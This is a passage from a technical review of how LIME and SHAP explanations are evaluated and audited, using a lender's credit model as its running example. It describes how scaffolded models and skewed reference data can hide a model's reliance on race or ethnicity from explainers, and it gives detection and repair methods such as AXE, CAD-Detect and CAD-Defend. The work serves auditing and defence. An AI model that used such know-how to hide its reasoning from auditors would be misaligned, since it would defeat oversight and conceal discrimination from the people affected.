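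The figures are weaker evidence against SHAP itself, because SHAP explained the probe while the interventions measured GPT-2. The probe may rely on features that reflect sentiment without influencing the next word. If so, even a perfect explanation of the probe would fail the test. Treating an explanation of the probe as an explanation of GPT-2 is similar to the mistake of treating an explanation of the lender's model as an explanation of why people default.

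The result for direction has another problem, which comes from averaging each feature's SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, that average equals the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean in those sentences and its mean in the reference data. Both samples came from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to arbitrary. The probe's raw weights, which don't have this problem, correlated at 0.410 with the direction of the effects.

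SHAP did somewhat better on single sentences, which is how an auditor would use it. For this test, the researchers removed features instead of increasing them. Among the features active in a sentence, the average correlation with direction was still low, at 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural one.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a phrase with a sentiment word, SHAP distinguished the changed features from the others with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted a sentiment word, the score was 0.520. SHAP was much better at identifying evidence that was present than evidence that had been removed. Auditors therefore have reason to be cautious about explanations of cases where the important fact may be an absence, such as a blank credit history, although this result comes from one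 small model and one task.

### Choosing scores before seeing the results

An evaluator who can choose among several scores, each with several baselines, can nearly always find a combination that ranks a preferred explainer first. Suppose five explainers are equally good and an evaluator ranks them once with each of 11 baselines. If the rankings were independent, a given explainer would have a $1-0.8^{11}$, or about 91%, chance of coming first at least once. Real rankings are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but the evaluator could also vary the score, the number of features removed and the sample of cases.

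Independent checks of the scores give little reason to trust any one of them. Sarpong and Commey cite a 2019 study by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular fidelity measures correlated only weakly, and the method ranked highest by one measure often came last on another. Someone who chooses a score after seeing the results can therefore determine which method ranks first.

The best protection is to write down the choices before running anything. For the lender's model, the plan would specify which output to explain, how to select the applicants, how many features to remove, how to handle negative attributions, and which baseline to use. It would also specify which score decides the comparison, with the other scores treated as supporting evidence.

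The audit's question should determine whether baseline values come from approved applicants or all applicants, as it should for SHAP's reference data. Auditors should also plan to test at least one other defensible baseline, preferably one that differs from SHAP's reference data, because a matching baseline gives SHAP the advantage described above. If the winner changes with the baseline, they should report that the ranking depends on the comparison being made.

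Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting at least one measure of fidelity, one of stability and one sanity check. For removal scores, Zhang and McMillan's evidence is a good reason to report deletion and insertion together. It is just as important to include controls, such as a random ranking of the same number of features, which shows what an uninformative explanation would score. Huang and Chan's results show that real methods do not always beat a random ranking. An auditor should report the worst cases along with the averages, and check whether a single group of applicants accounts for the result, as a single dataset, BoolQ, did for Grad-ELLM.

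Infidelity and all the removal scores depend on the model's outputs for altered inputs, so they are unreliable if the model answers such inputs differently from real ones. They also have no agreed threshold for a good enough explanation.

A reader given only one favourable score should ask for the attributions, the list of cases and the baseline values. With these and query access to the model, anyone can recompute a removal score under a different baseline in an afternoon, without rerunning the explainer.

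## Why an explanation can misrepresent the model

LIME and SHAP explain a model using only its outputs for the inputs they submit. Two models that gave the same output for every one of those inputs would get identical explanations, no matter how much they differed on other inputs. Most of the submitted inputs are perturbed versions of real ones, so an explanation mostly describes how the model handles artificial data.

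With ten features in Kernel SHAP, all but two of the 1,024 feature subsets (99.8%) produce hybrids of the applicant and a reference case. Some hybrids resemble real applicants, especially if the features are nearly independent.

### What real decisions leave open

Attributions can change even when the model's outputs for real cases do not. In the two-feature example, A and B are always equal in real data, and a model that outputs A gets attributions of 0.5 for A and 0 for B at the case (1,1). Suppose we change only the model's outputs for the two combinations that never occur, so that (1,0) gives 0 instead of 1 and (0,1) gives 1 instead of 0. Keeping only A from the case then gives an average output of 0.5, and keeping only B gives 1, so the attributions become 0 for A and 0.5 for B.

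More generally, let $p$ be the model's output at (1,0) and $q$ its output at (0,1). The Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_A=\frac{1+p-q}{4},\qquad \phi_B=\frac{1-p+q}{4}.$$

The two always add up to 0.5, because under the sum rule their total depends only on the model's outputs for real cases. The split between them depends entirely on $p$ and $q$.

| What the model outputs | Output at (1,0) | Output at (0,1) | $\phi_A$ | $\phi_B$ |
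|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 only if A and B are both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 if either is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

LIME's coefficients are again twice the SHAP values in every row, so they depend on the unreal inputs in the same way.

The SHAP attributions in each row are correct for its model if absent features are independent of those kept. But they can mislead a reader who takes them as an account of how the model decides real cases, because they depend partly on its behaviour on unreal inputs, which is a poor guide to those decisions. A scaffolded model is an extreme case, designed to respond differently to an explainer's perturbations than to real cases so that the explanation hides what it uses. SHAP's attributions must still add up to the same total, so any credit that the hidden feature loses goes to other features, and a refused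 applicant would receive false reasons instead of the true one.

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue from this dependence that an explainer with access only to inputs and outputs can never certify that a model reasons fairly, because a fair model and an unfair one could give the same output for every input the explainer submits. Their proof is only a sketch, and it assumes that the outputs match. Kernel SHAP also submits real cases, namely the applicant and the reference cases, and a model that decided those differently would usually have a different total to divide among the features. But the total can be right while the division is wrong, so their warning still applies to the individual attributions. It does not rule out other tests an auditor can run with query access, such as comparing how the model treats real and altered cases.

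An explanation therefore depends on more than the model's real decisions. It also depends on the model's outputs for artificial inputs, on the reference data and on the user's settings. An honest analyst can make a mistake with any of these three, and someone who wants a particular result can exploit them.

### Outputs for unreal inputs

A model's training does not determine what it should output for impossible applicants, and Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rule of Thumb* that attributions based on such outputs could be arbitrary. An honest analyst may therefore report a chance result of training as a reason for the decision.

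Rawal and colleagues altered a diabetes dataset so that age was uncorrelated with the disease, then trained a model on it. SHAP and LIME both still gave age some importance. This result is misleading for a researcher studying diabetes, but it is weaker evidence that the explainers misdescribed the model, because a model can make good use of a feature that is uncorrelated with the outcome, as in the earlier example of the seasonal bonus.

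Routine checks for data errors can also distort an explanation. Suppose the lender's system catches typing errors by refusing any application in which the credit history is longer than the applicant's adult life. No correctly entered application triggers this rule, but many of the explainer's perturbed versions would. When explaining why a real applicant was refused, the explainer would then attribute some of the refusal to age and length of credit history, even though the rule played no part in it.

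A lender could hide its model's use of ethnicity by changing how the model treats impossible applications. This would have no effect on its business, but would largely determine what LIME and SHAP report. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that both explainers can miss a model's reliance on race or gender.

A company might treat unusual queries differently to hide discrimination, but Carmichael and Scheirer note that it might also do so for privacy reasons, or to stop others from copying its model by querying it repeatedly. An auditor who found such a difference would know that the explanations were unreliable but would not know the company's motive.

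### Reference data

If every reference case has the same value as the applicant for some feature, SHAP gives that feature an attribution of zero, because replacing a value with an identical one never changes the output. An auditor might choose reference cases from the applicant's own ethnic group to compare the applicant with similar people. Ethnicity would then get zero in every explanation, even if the model used only ethnicity.

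Chance can produce the same result. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues observe in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) that some explainers in the public SHAP software keep only 100 randomly chosen rows when the user supplies more. If a group makes up 2% of borrowers, about 13% of such samples would contain nobody from it ($0.98^{100}\approx 0.13$). For an applicant outside that group, SHAP would then attribute none of the decision to group membership.

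LIME's default bins depend on a sample too. If the sample came mainly from wealthy customers, most ordinary incomes would fall into the lowest bin, and LIME would not distinguish between them.

An auditor often has to rely on the lender for reference data, since privacy rules may prevent the lender from sharing all its customers' records. The lender may also have a strong interest in the result. If its approval rates differ between ethnic groups, it may argue that income and debts account for the difference and cite SHAP as evidence. Laberge and colleagues showed that the choice of reference data can cut a sensitive feature's SHAP attribution by up to 90%. An auditor who reran SHAP on the lender's sample would get the lender's figures whether or not the sample was representative.

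### Settings and stand-in models

An unsuitable setting can make a decision appear to have no reasons. Suppose an auditor who sees only approvals and refusals runs LIME with a narrow kernel. If every perturbation with any real weight is a refusal, all the surrogate's coefficients will be close to zero. Rawal and colleagues note more generally that LIME and SHAP work best when the output varies as a few features change, which is often not the case for models that output only yes or no.

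The number of features shown matters too. Suppose income, debts and missed payments each have an attribution of −0.10 in a refusal, while ethnicity, postcode and country of birth each have −0.08. An explanation limited to three features would list only the financial ones and omit the other three, which together account for −0.24 of a total of −0.54. An auditor who chose three features to keep the report short would have no reason to suspect that the omitted ones mattered.

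Anyone with a stake in the result could try several defensible settings and publish the most favourable explanation. Every figure in it would be correct, and another analyst who used the same settings would reproduce it.

An auditor who cannot query the model has even more freedom, because they can choose which stand-in model to explain. Rawal and colleagues repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings by The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies. They had no access to Amazon's system, so they trained several models to imitate it, using product listings collected from the site, and explained those models instead. The stand-ins were about equally accurate (69% to 72%). For The Markup's version, a random forest, SHAP ranked whether the product was an Amazon brand as most important, followed by its reviews. Rawal and colleagues then trained another random forest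 with the software's default settings. It was also 69% accurate, but SHAP ranked its features differently.

Stand-ins that agree on every real case may still differ on the hybrids that SHAP creates, as in the two-feature example. Equally accurate stand-ins may also make different mistakes on real listings. Either way, a company could dispute an unwelcome finding by producing an equally accurate stand-in with a more flattering explanation, and an auditor could choose the stand-in that best supported a complaint.

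### How far explanations fell in published tests

In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer measured how much scaffolding distorts explanations by comparing models with and without it on three datasets. Each model was supposed to base its real decisions on a single sensitive feature, which was race in COMPAS, gender in German Credit (data on loan applicants) and the white share of the population in Communities and Crime (data on American communities). A good explanation should rank that feature first.

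Their fidelity score is a rank correlation between the correct ordering of the features and the explainer's ordering. In the correct ordering, the feature that the model uses comes first and all the unused features tie for last. The explainer's ordering has no ties, because it puts even irrelevant features in some order. The two orderings therefore cannot match exactly, and even a perfect explanation scores below 1. Carmichael and Scheirer do not discuss this ceiling, but it follows from their definition. If a model uses one of $F$ features and the explainer ranks it first, the correlation is

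$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{3}{F+1}},$$

which is 0.52 for ten features, 0.31 for thirty and 0.17 for a hundred. (The published formula also divides by the number of features, but the reported scores can't include that step, because no model with three or more features could then score above 0.29.)

This is why explanations of the honest models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. A scaffolded model's score means little unless it is compared with the honest model's score on the same dataset. Carmichael and Scheirer tested two versions of the scaffolded model on two of the datasets and one version on German Credit.

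| Dataset | Explainer | Honest model | Scaffolded, first version | Scaffolded, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| German Credit | LIME | 0.27 | 0.18 | – |
| German Credit | SHAP | 0.24 | 0.12 | – |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The scores varied little when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, with standard deviations of at most 0.02, so most of the falls are too large to be noise. The exception is SHAP on Communities and Crime, where the score barely moved because SHAP's explanations of the honest model already scored so poorly that scaffolding could hardly lower the score further.

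The falls in score are easier to interpret as changes in ranking. When a model uses only one feature, the score falls linearly as that feature drops from first place to the middle of the list, where the score reaches zero. With thirty features, a score of 0.31 would put the feature first, 0.23 would put it about fifth on average, and 0.10 about eleventh. Even the fall to 0.23 could remove race from a list of the top three reasons. For SHAP on German Credit, the score halved, which is equivalent to gender dropping from first place to halfway towards the middle, provided that it came first for the honest model.

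Hiding a feature from SHAP changed some of the model's decisions on real cases. In Carmichael and Scheirer's tests, the scaffolded models tested with LIME matched the intended decisions on at least 99% of real cases, while those tested with SHAP matched 83% on German Credit and 91% to 93% on COMPAS. SHAP's hybrids are closer to real cases than LIME's perturbations are, so a model that decides differently on the hybrids will also decide differently for some real people. A lender might not accept a change in one decision out of six, as happened on German Credit. Slack and colleagues found similar agreement in their own SHAP tests, with 80% on German Credit and 91% on COMPAS. On Communities and Crime, however, they reported 75%, while Carmichael and Scheirer reported 97% to 99%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

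Two later studies repeated the demonstration. One of them, *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025), obtained almost the same results on COMPAS as Slack and colleagues. It mostly used the original code, so the replication makes a reporting error unlikely but would not reveal a mistake in the code.

Rawal and colleagues ran ten tests on credit and criminal justice data and counted how often each explainer ranked the sensitive feature first. LIME and SHAP ranked it first in at most 5% of cases in all but one test, and in that test an irrelevant feature came first more often than the sensitive one. Their own explainer, which uses only the model's decisions on real cases, ranked the sensitive feature first more than 89% of the time in every test. This supports the view that the perturbations cause the failure.

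Slack and colleagues' results for SHAP were more mixed. In some of their tests, SHAP still ranked race first in about 30% of cases. How often the explainers fail evidently depends on the details of the test, and the 5% figure may not apply to other models.

### The limits of these tests

Most of this evidence comes from small tables. Slack and colleagues used data on 6,172 defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants. Like Carmichael and Scheirer, they also ran LIME without its default binning, so these LIME results may not apply to the software as most people run it.

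The models were artificial too. In the COMPAS test, the rule for real cases labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. A table of decisions by race would expose such a model without any explainer. A real lender's model would be more likely to combine ethnicity with dozens of legitimate features, so a difference in approval rates would not show whether ethnicity itself had played a part. Auditors most need an explanation in such cases, but these tests do not measure how well LIME and SHAP would handle them. If the model relied only slightly on ethnicity, there would be less to hide, but ethnicity would also start lower in the explanation's ranking of features, so a smaller change could push it too far down for an auditor to notice.

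The studies of scaffolded models are also less independent than their number suggests. Carmichael and Scheirer, Chauhan and colleagues, and Rawal and colleagues all reproduced the design of Slack and colleagues, and all of them used COMPAS or similar data. Together they are strong evidence that this design works under these conditions, but they add much less to our knowledge of other models.

Laberge and colleagues' evidence on reference data comes from trained models rather than artificial rules. They trained neural networks, random forests and boosted trees on four datasets, the largest of which had 48,842 records. Across 46 tests, the sensitive feature's attribution typically fell by about 90% on two of the datasets and about 50% on the other two. These attributions were averaged over many people to explain a difference between groups, so the effect on one applicant's explanation could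 be larger or smaller. The tests covered only the version of SHAP that draws absent features independently.

None of these studies reports a company using a scaffolded model or deliberately skewed reference data in a real audit. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because an auditor who relied on LIME or SHAP alone would not detect a successful attempt.

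## Checking whether a model treats an explainer's queries differently

To compute most of the usual quality scores for a LIME or SHAP explanation, an auditor queries the model with altered inputs, as the explainers do. A scaffolded model will probably respond to these inputs as it did to the explainer's, so a false explanation can get a good score. Checks based on real cases are harder to game.

### Why a misleading explanation can score well

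Suppose the lender's model decides real applications by ethnicity but perturbed ones by income. LIME then gives income most of the weight, and its surrogate matches the model's output on nearly all the perturbations. An auditor who measures the surrogate's fit on those perturbations, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggested, will find it excellent. That measurement is accurate, because income does determine the model's outputs on perturbations, but the auditor can't learn from it how the model treats real applicants.

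Removal scores can fail in the same way. Suppose a model refuses a low-income applicant because of ethnicity, but judges altered applications by income. Replacing the applicant's income with a typical one makes the model approve the application. Replacing the ethnicity leaves the income low, so the model refuses again. An explanation that ranks income first therefore scores better than one that ranks ethnicity first, even though ethnicity caused the real refusal.

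*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the advantage infidelity gives to a matching explainer extends to any score that measures how well an explanation predicts the model's outputs in an artificial neighbourhood around the case. Depending on the neighbourhood, a form of LIME, the plain gradient or SHAP ranks first by definition, and the score cannot detect what that explainer misses.

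Other routine checks don't help much, because a false explanation still obeys SHAP's sum rule and can be stable from one run to the next. An evaluator could use a generative model to keep the altered inputs realistic, but Sarpong and Commey point out that someone must then validate that model too.

A simple check is to use real applicants similar to the one being explained, rather than altered inputs, and see whether the surrogate predicts the lender's decisions about them. In the example, the surrogate would be wrong whenever income and ethnicity would lead to different decisions.

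A surrogate can agree with a model on real cases and still misrepresent it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes surrogates optimised both to match a model's decisions on test data and to look fairer than the model. One check is to compare how often the surrogate matches the model in each group. A surrogate that matches 99% of decisions about the majority but only 60% of those about a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants still matches 95% overall. Any imperfect surrogate will show some difference between groups, and the paper notes that detection methods cannot eliminate this kind of misrepresentation in general.

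### Testing an explanation against real decisions

Rawal, Fu and colleagues propose a score called AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation). It is based on the idea that the features an explanation ranks highest should be enough to predict the model's decisions. The auditor needs a set of real cases, the model's decision on each, and the explanations to be tested, but doesn't need to query the model again.

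For each case, AXE takes the $n$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs. It finds the $k$ real cases that are closest on those features alone, and predicts the model's decision on the original case from the model's decisions on these neighbours. The score is the share of predictions that are right. The neighbours can differ between explanations, because each explanation may give the largest attributions to different features.

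Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two features and outputs 1 when the first is positive. The data form four clusters, centred at (2,2), (−2,2), (−2,−2) and (2,−2), and the explanation is for the case at (2,2). If an explanation ranks the first feature highest, the neighbours on that feature come from the two clusters on the right, where the model always outputs 1, so the score is close to 1. If it ranks the second feature highest, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters. The model outputs 1 for one cluster and 0 for the other, so the score is about 0.5.

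AXE was compared with the prediction gap on important features (PGI), the average change in a model's output when random noise is added to the highest-ranked features. With little noise, the first feature never drops below zero, so both explanations get a PGI of 0. More noise gives them different scores, but also makes the altered inputs more likely to be off-distribution. The right amount of noise depends on where the model's output changes, which the auditor doesn't know.

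To test AXE on misleading explanations, Rawal and colleagues recreated ten of the scaffolded models from *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Each model based its real decisions on one sensitive feature but was designed to make LIME or SHAP name one or two harmless features (decoys) instead. The researchers wrote explanations by hand that ranked the sensitive feature, a decoy or some other feature first, then scored them. The table covers the six models with a single decoy. Higher is better for both scores.

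| Dataset | Explainer misled | PGI: sensitive | PGI: decoy | PGI: others | AXE: sensitive | AXE: decoy | AXE: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | LIME | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.018 | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.617 |
| German Credit | SHAP | 0.037 | 0 | 0.037 | 0.990 | 0.690 | 0.622 |
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.006 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.992 | 0.739 | 0.534 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.968 | 0.761 | 0.527 |
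| Communities and Crime | LIME | 0.103 | 0 | 0.029 | 1.000 | 0.765 | 0.793 |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 0.089 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.985 | 0.765 | 0.790 |

AXE scored the correct explanation above the decoys for all ten models. PGI failed to do so for three. A companion score, which adds noise to the lowest-ranked features and rewards small changes in the prediction, failed for seven, though sometimes by only a few thousandths.

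PGI did worse than its three failures suggest, because Rawal and colleagues counted only how the sensitive feature compared with the decoys. For the COMPAS model designed to mislead LIME, PGI ranked race above the decoy but well below the average of the remaining features, even though those features had no influence on real decisions. PGI clearly ranked the sensitive feature first for only four of the ten models, all on Communities and Crime.

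The test was easy for AXE because a single feature determined the real decisions, so neighbours matched on that feature nearly always had the same label. It would be harder to use AXE to recognise a correct explanation of a model that combined ethnicity with a dozen other features, because neighbours matched on only a few of those features could have received different decisions.

The scores also need a baseline. If a lender approves 80% of applicants, an explanation that names an irrelevant feature can still score about 0.8, because most of any applicant's neighbours were approved. A single explanation's score is coarse, too. Rawal and colleagues scored four explanations of one diabetes prediction using five neighbours, and got 0.4 for the plain gradient, 0.6 for LIME, 0.8 for Integrated Gradients and 1.0 for SHAP. Each step of 0.2 probably represents one neighbour, which is little evidence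 for preferring one explainer to another.

AXE also can't distinguish a feature that the model uses from one that is only correlated with it. In the example where A and B are always equal and the model outputs A, an explanation that names B gets a perfect score. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) argues for ignoring unrealistic inputs because two models that decide real cases by the same mechanism should get the same explanation. That is a good principle for explaining decisions about real people, but an auditor who found that ethnicity predicted the lender's decisions would still not know whether the model took ethnicity as an input or used postcode as a substitute for it.

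In an audit, AXE is most useful for comparing the explainer's output with a specific alternative. The auditor could score the SHAP explanations, then score a version that ranks ethnicity first. If the second version predicts real decisions much better, the SHAP explanations are suspect. The cause could be scaffolding, a badly chosen kernel width or too few samples. To find out whether the model is responsible, the auditor has to examine its outputs on the explainer's queries.

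### Comparing each answer with similar real cases

Carmichael and Scheirer's test for this, KNN-CAD (k-nearest neighbours conditional anomaly detector), works when the auditor sees only approvals and refusals. It looks for unusual answers by measuring how well the model's answer to an input fits its answers to similar real cases. An ordinary anomaly detector would be of little use because it looks for unusual inputs, so it would flag many of an explainer's perturbations even if the model treated them like any other input.

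The auditor first gathers real cases independently, so that they are unlikely to overlap with the data used to build the model, and submits each one to the model. The answers show how the model normally behaves. To score the answer to a new input, KNN-CAD finds the nearest real cases, 15 of them in the main experiments, and separates those that received the same answer from those that received the other one. It then summarises the distances in each group as a single number, such as their average or maximum. If $d_{\text{same}}$ and $d_{\text{other}}$ are these two numbers, the score is

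$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}.$$

Suppose the model refuses an altered application. Among similar real applicants, those it refused are at a distance of 1 from the altered application, and those it approved are at a distance of 3. The refusal scores 3/(3+1) = 0.75, so it fits the model's usual behaviour. If the distances are reversed, the refusal scores 1/(1+3) = 0.25 and seems inconsistent with that behaviour. The score is 1 when all the similar applicants received the same answer as the altered application, and 0 when none did.

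Carmichael and Scheirer standardised the features, then measured distance by adding up the differences on each one. In the main experiments they summarised each group by its largest distance, so a single neighbour can strongly affect the score. If the farthest of 14 refused neighbours is at a distance of 2 and the only approved neighbour is at 1, a refusal scores only 0.33, even though it matches 14 of the 15 neighbours. When they compared alternatives on Communities and Crime, the smallest distance worked best overall.

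The neighbours are needed because a yes-or-no answer alone gives almost no evidence of whether it is genuine. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied a related form of dishonesty, in which a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained a detector on about 1,050 small classifiers and tested it on unseen ones. With only the yes-or-no answer, the detector scored about 0.50 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), however much data or computing power it had. Access to the model's raw numerical score added 0.08 on average, and access to its last and first hidden layers added another 0.06 and 0.05, respectively.

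This result does not contradict KNN-CAD, because the detector assessed each answer without seeing how the same model had answered similar inputs. Goyal and colleagues note that it would have had to learn the audited model itself to do better. KNN-CAD does this roughly, by approximating the model from its real decisions. One low score is still weak evidence, because even a model that treats all queries the same way may give different answers for two similar applicants on either side of a cut-off.

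### From single answers to a judgement on the model

The second procedure, CAD-Detect, combines many of these scores to test the model as a whole. The auditor sets aside some of the real cases (a tenth in the published experiments) and uses the rest as the neighbours. The auditor uses KNN-CAD to score the model's answers to the held-out cases, then runs LIME's or SHAP's sampling procedure on the same cases, submits the resulting perturbations to the model, and scores those answers too.

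If the model treats both kinds of input alike, the two sets of scores should be similar. If it is scaffolded, many of its decisions on perturbations will differ from its decisions on the nearest real cases, so the perturbations will have lower scores. For example, the model may approve a perturbation because of its income but reject the closest real applicants because of their ethnic group.

Carmichael and Scheirer measure the gap by plotting the cumulative distribution of each set of scores, which shows the share of scores at or below each value, and subtracting the area under the real-case curve from the area under the perturbation curve. This is simpler than it sounds. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the full curve equals 1 minus the average score, so the result is, apart from small errors in calculating the areas,

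$$\Delta=\bar s_{\text{real}}-\bar s_{\text{perturbed}}.$$

If answers to real cases score 0.80 on average and answers to perturbations score 0.55, $\Delta$ is 0.25. The auditor raises an alarm if $\Delta$ reaches a chosen threshold.

The table shows the results for the honest and scaffolded models described in the previous section. The honest models based all their answers on the sensitive feature, including those to perturbations.

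| Dataset | Explainer | $\Delta$, honest model | $\Delta$, scaffolded, first version | $\Delta$, scaffolded, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| German Credit | LIME | 0.07 | 0.18 | – |
| German Credit | SHAP | −0.05 | 0.12 | – |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

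For each explainer, every scaffolded model had a larger $\Delta$ than every unscaffolded one. Carmichael and Scheirer report that with SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 would have detected all the scaffolded models without a false alarm. With LIME, the threshold would have had to be between 0.11 and 0.12.

### Why the margin is so thin with LIME

LIME's perturbations are further from real data than SHAP's hybrids, so even an honest model looks somewhat suspicious when tested on them. If an input is far from all real cases, its distances to the two groups of neighbours are nearly equal, and the model's answer hardly affects the score unless all the neighbours received the same decision. With distances of 10 and 11, for example, the score is 0.52 for one answer and 0.48 for the other. An honest model's average score is therefore lower on such inputs and harder to distinguish from a scaffolded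 model's. On SHAP's hybrids, the honest models scored about as well as on real cases, or slightly better.

The range for LIME is narrow because one threshold has to work for all three datasets. It must be above 0.11, the value for the honest COMPAS model, and no higher than 0.12, the value for the scaffolded Communities and Crime models. Within each dataset the gaps are wider, at 0.19 for COMPAS, 0.11 for German Credit and 0.03 for Communities and Crime.

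Over ten trials, the two figures that set the range each had a standard deviation of 0.01, as large as the gap between them. If the results are normally distributed around their averages, a threshold of 0.115 would wrongly flag the honest COMPAS model about three times in ten and miss each scaffolded Communities and Crime model about as often. With SHAP, a threshold of 0.06 would be several standard deviations from every result in the table.

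Carmichael and Scheirer chose these thresholds using the same results they were meant to classify, and did not test them on new models. The perfect detection rate therefore describes how well the two groups separated in these experiments and doesn't predict how often an auditor would be right. The separation is unlikely to be due to chance. If $\Delta$ carried no information and the models were independent, all five scaffolded models would have only a 1 in 56 chance of scoring above all three honest ones. But three honest models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level.

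The honest models were also unusually simple, since each followed one rule everywhere. A real lender's model might behave more erratically on unfamiliar inputs and so have a larger $\Delta$ even without scaffolding. An auditor could train several stand-in models, without scaffolding, on the lender's real decisions. Their values of $\Delta$ would show roughly how large a difference can arise for an honest model with that data and that explainer. The method is untested, and a stand-in may treat unfamiliar inputs differently from an honest version of the lender's model, but it seems safer than using a threshold based on data about defendants in Florida.

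### How many cases and queries the test needs

The test needs few queries. On COMPAS, $\Delta$ became much more consistent as the number of perturbations rose to about 1,000, with little further change after that. A single LIME explanation with the settings used in these experiments takes 5,000 perturbations, and explaining every case in the test set would have produced millions. An auditor who has already run LIME or SHAP on many applicants can therefore reuse a sample of the model's outputs without making more queries.

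Real cases may be harder to get, and Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that collecting them can be expensive. Their scores were almost as accurate when only 10% of the COMPAS data, at most about 600 people, supplied the neighbours. But $\Delta$ also depends on the average score of the held-out cases. If an auditor has 600 real cases and holds out a tenth, that average comes from only 60 cases. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, its standard error would be about 0.04. That is tolerable for SHAP, where the gap was 0.12, but too large to detect a gap of 0.01 with LIME. The standard deviations in the ten trials probably don't reflect this source of error, because the trials seem to have reused the same real cases.

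Scoring each of the 600 cases against the other 599 would be a better use of them, and would reduce the standard error to about 0.012 without further queries. The auditor should also repeat the calculation on random resamples of the real cases and report the range of $\Delta$ along with the average.

A model could also detect an explainer from the order of its queries, even if each input looked realistic, because an explainer normally submits thousands of variations on one applicant in a row. Carmichael and Scheirer recommend mixing the perturbations of different applicants and limiting the rate of queries to avoid alerting the company.

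They did not test models that treat perturbations differently only some of the time. $\Delta$ is an average over many applicants, so a large discrepancy for a few of them might barely change it. Calculating $\Delta$ separately for each applicant would help, at least where there are enough perturbations and the case is important enough to justify the work.

An alarm shows that the model's outputs for perturbations don't fit its real decisions, but it doesn't show why. The lender's check for typing errors could trigger one, because the model would reject many perturbations as impossible even if it had approved the most similar real applicants. The auditor would then have good reason to distrust the explanations, even though the lender hadn't tried to deceive anyone.

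An explanation can be wrong even when a detector raises no alarm. If skewed reference data have kept SHAP from showing the role of ethnicity, CAD-Detect will find nothing unusual, because the model treats the explainer's queries like any others. AXE might still reveal the problem if the auditor used it on a representative sample of applicants, since explanations that left out ethnicity would predict the lender's decisions worse than those that included it.

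## Recovering a usable explanation from a suspect model

After finding that a model handles perturbed inputs differently from real cases, an auditor still needs to know why it rejected a particular applicant. The auditor can discard the outputs that look false and fit the explanation to the rest, or base the explanation on realistic inputs, which a scaffolded model is more likely to handle as it does real applicants.

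### Discarding suspicious answers

CAD-Defend, which Carmichael and Scheirer designed as a companion to CAD-Detect, changes how LIME or SHAP collects its sample:

1. The auditor gathers trusted real cases, records the model's decision on each, and chooses a threshold.
2. LIME or SHAP generates its usual perturbations of the applicant, and the model answers them.
3. KNN-CAD scores each answer by how well it fits the model's decisions on the nearest real cases.
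4. CAD-Defend drops every perturbation whose answer scores below the threshold, generates new ones, and repeats this until it has the full number.
5. LIME or SHAP fits its explanation to the perturbations that remain.

The experiments used a threshold of 0.75, at which an answer passes only if the neighbours that received the other decision are at least three times as far away as those that received the same one. Few answers pass unless nearly all 15 neighbours received the same decision.

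The table gives the fidelity scores before and after the repair. They use the same scale as the earlier scores, so they are best compared with the honest model's scores.

| Dataset | Explainer | Honest model | Scaffolded, first version | Scaffolded, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.23 → 0.30 | 0.10 → 0.31 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.24 → 0.26 |
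| German Credit | LIME | 0.27 → 0.27 | 0.18 → 0.27 | – |
| German Credit | SHAP | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.12 → 0.27 | – |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 0.21 → 0.16 | 0.16 → 0.20 | 0.17 → 0.31 |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 0.08 → 0.20 | 0.07 → 0.19 | 0.07 → 0.30 |

The repair raised every scaffolded model's score. In the worst case, COMPAS with LIME, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.31, matching the honest model. On German Credit with SHAP, it more than doubled. But the repair also lowered one honest model's score, on Communities and Crime with LIME, from 0.21 to 0.16. A strict filter removes perturbations close to a model's cut-offs, where real neighbours disagree, and these often show what changes a decision. It therefore makes sense to run CAD-Detect first and report the explanation both with and without the repair.

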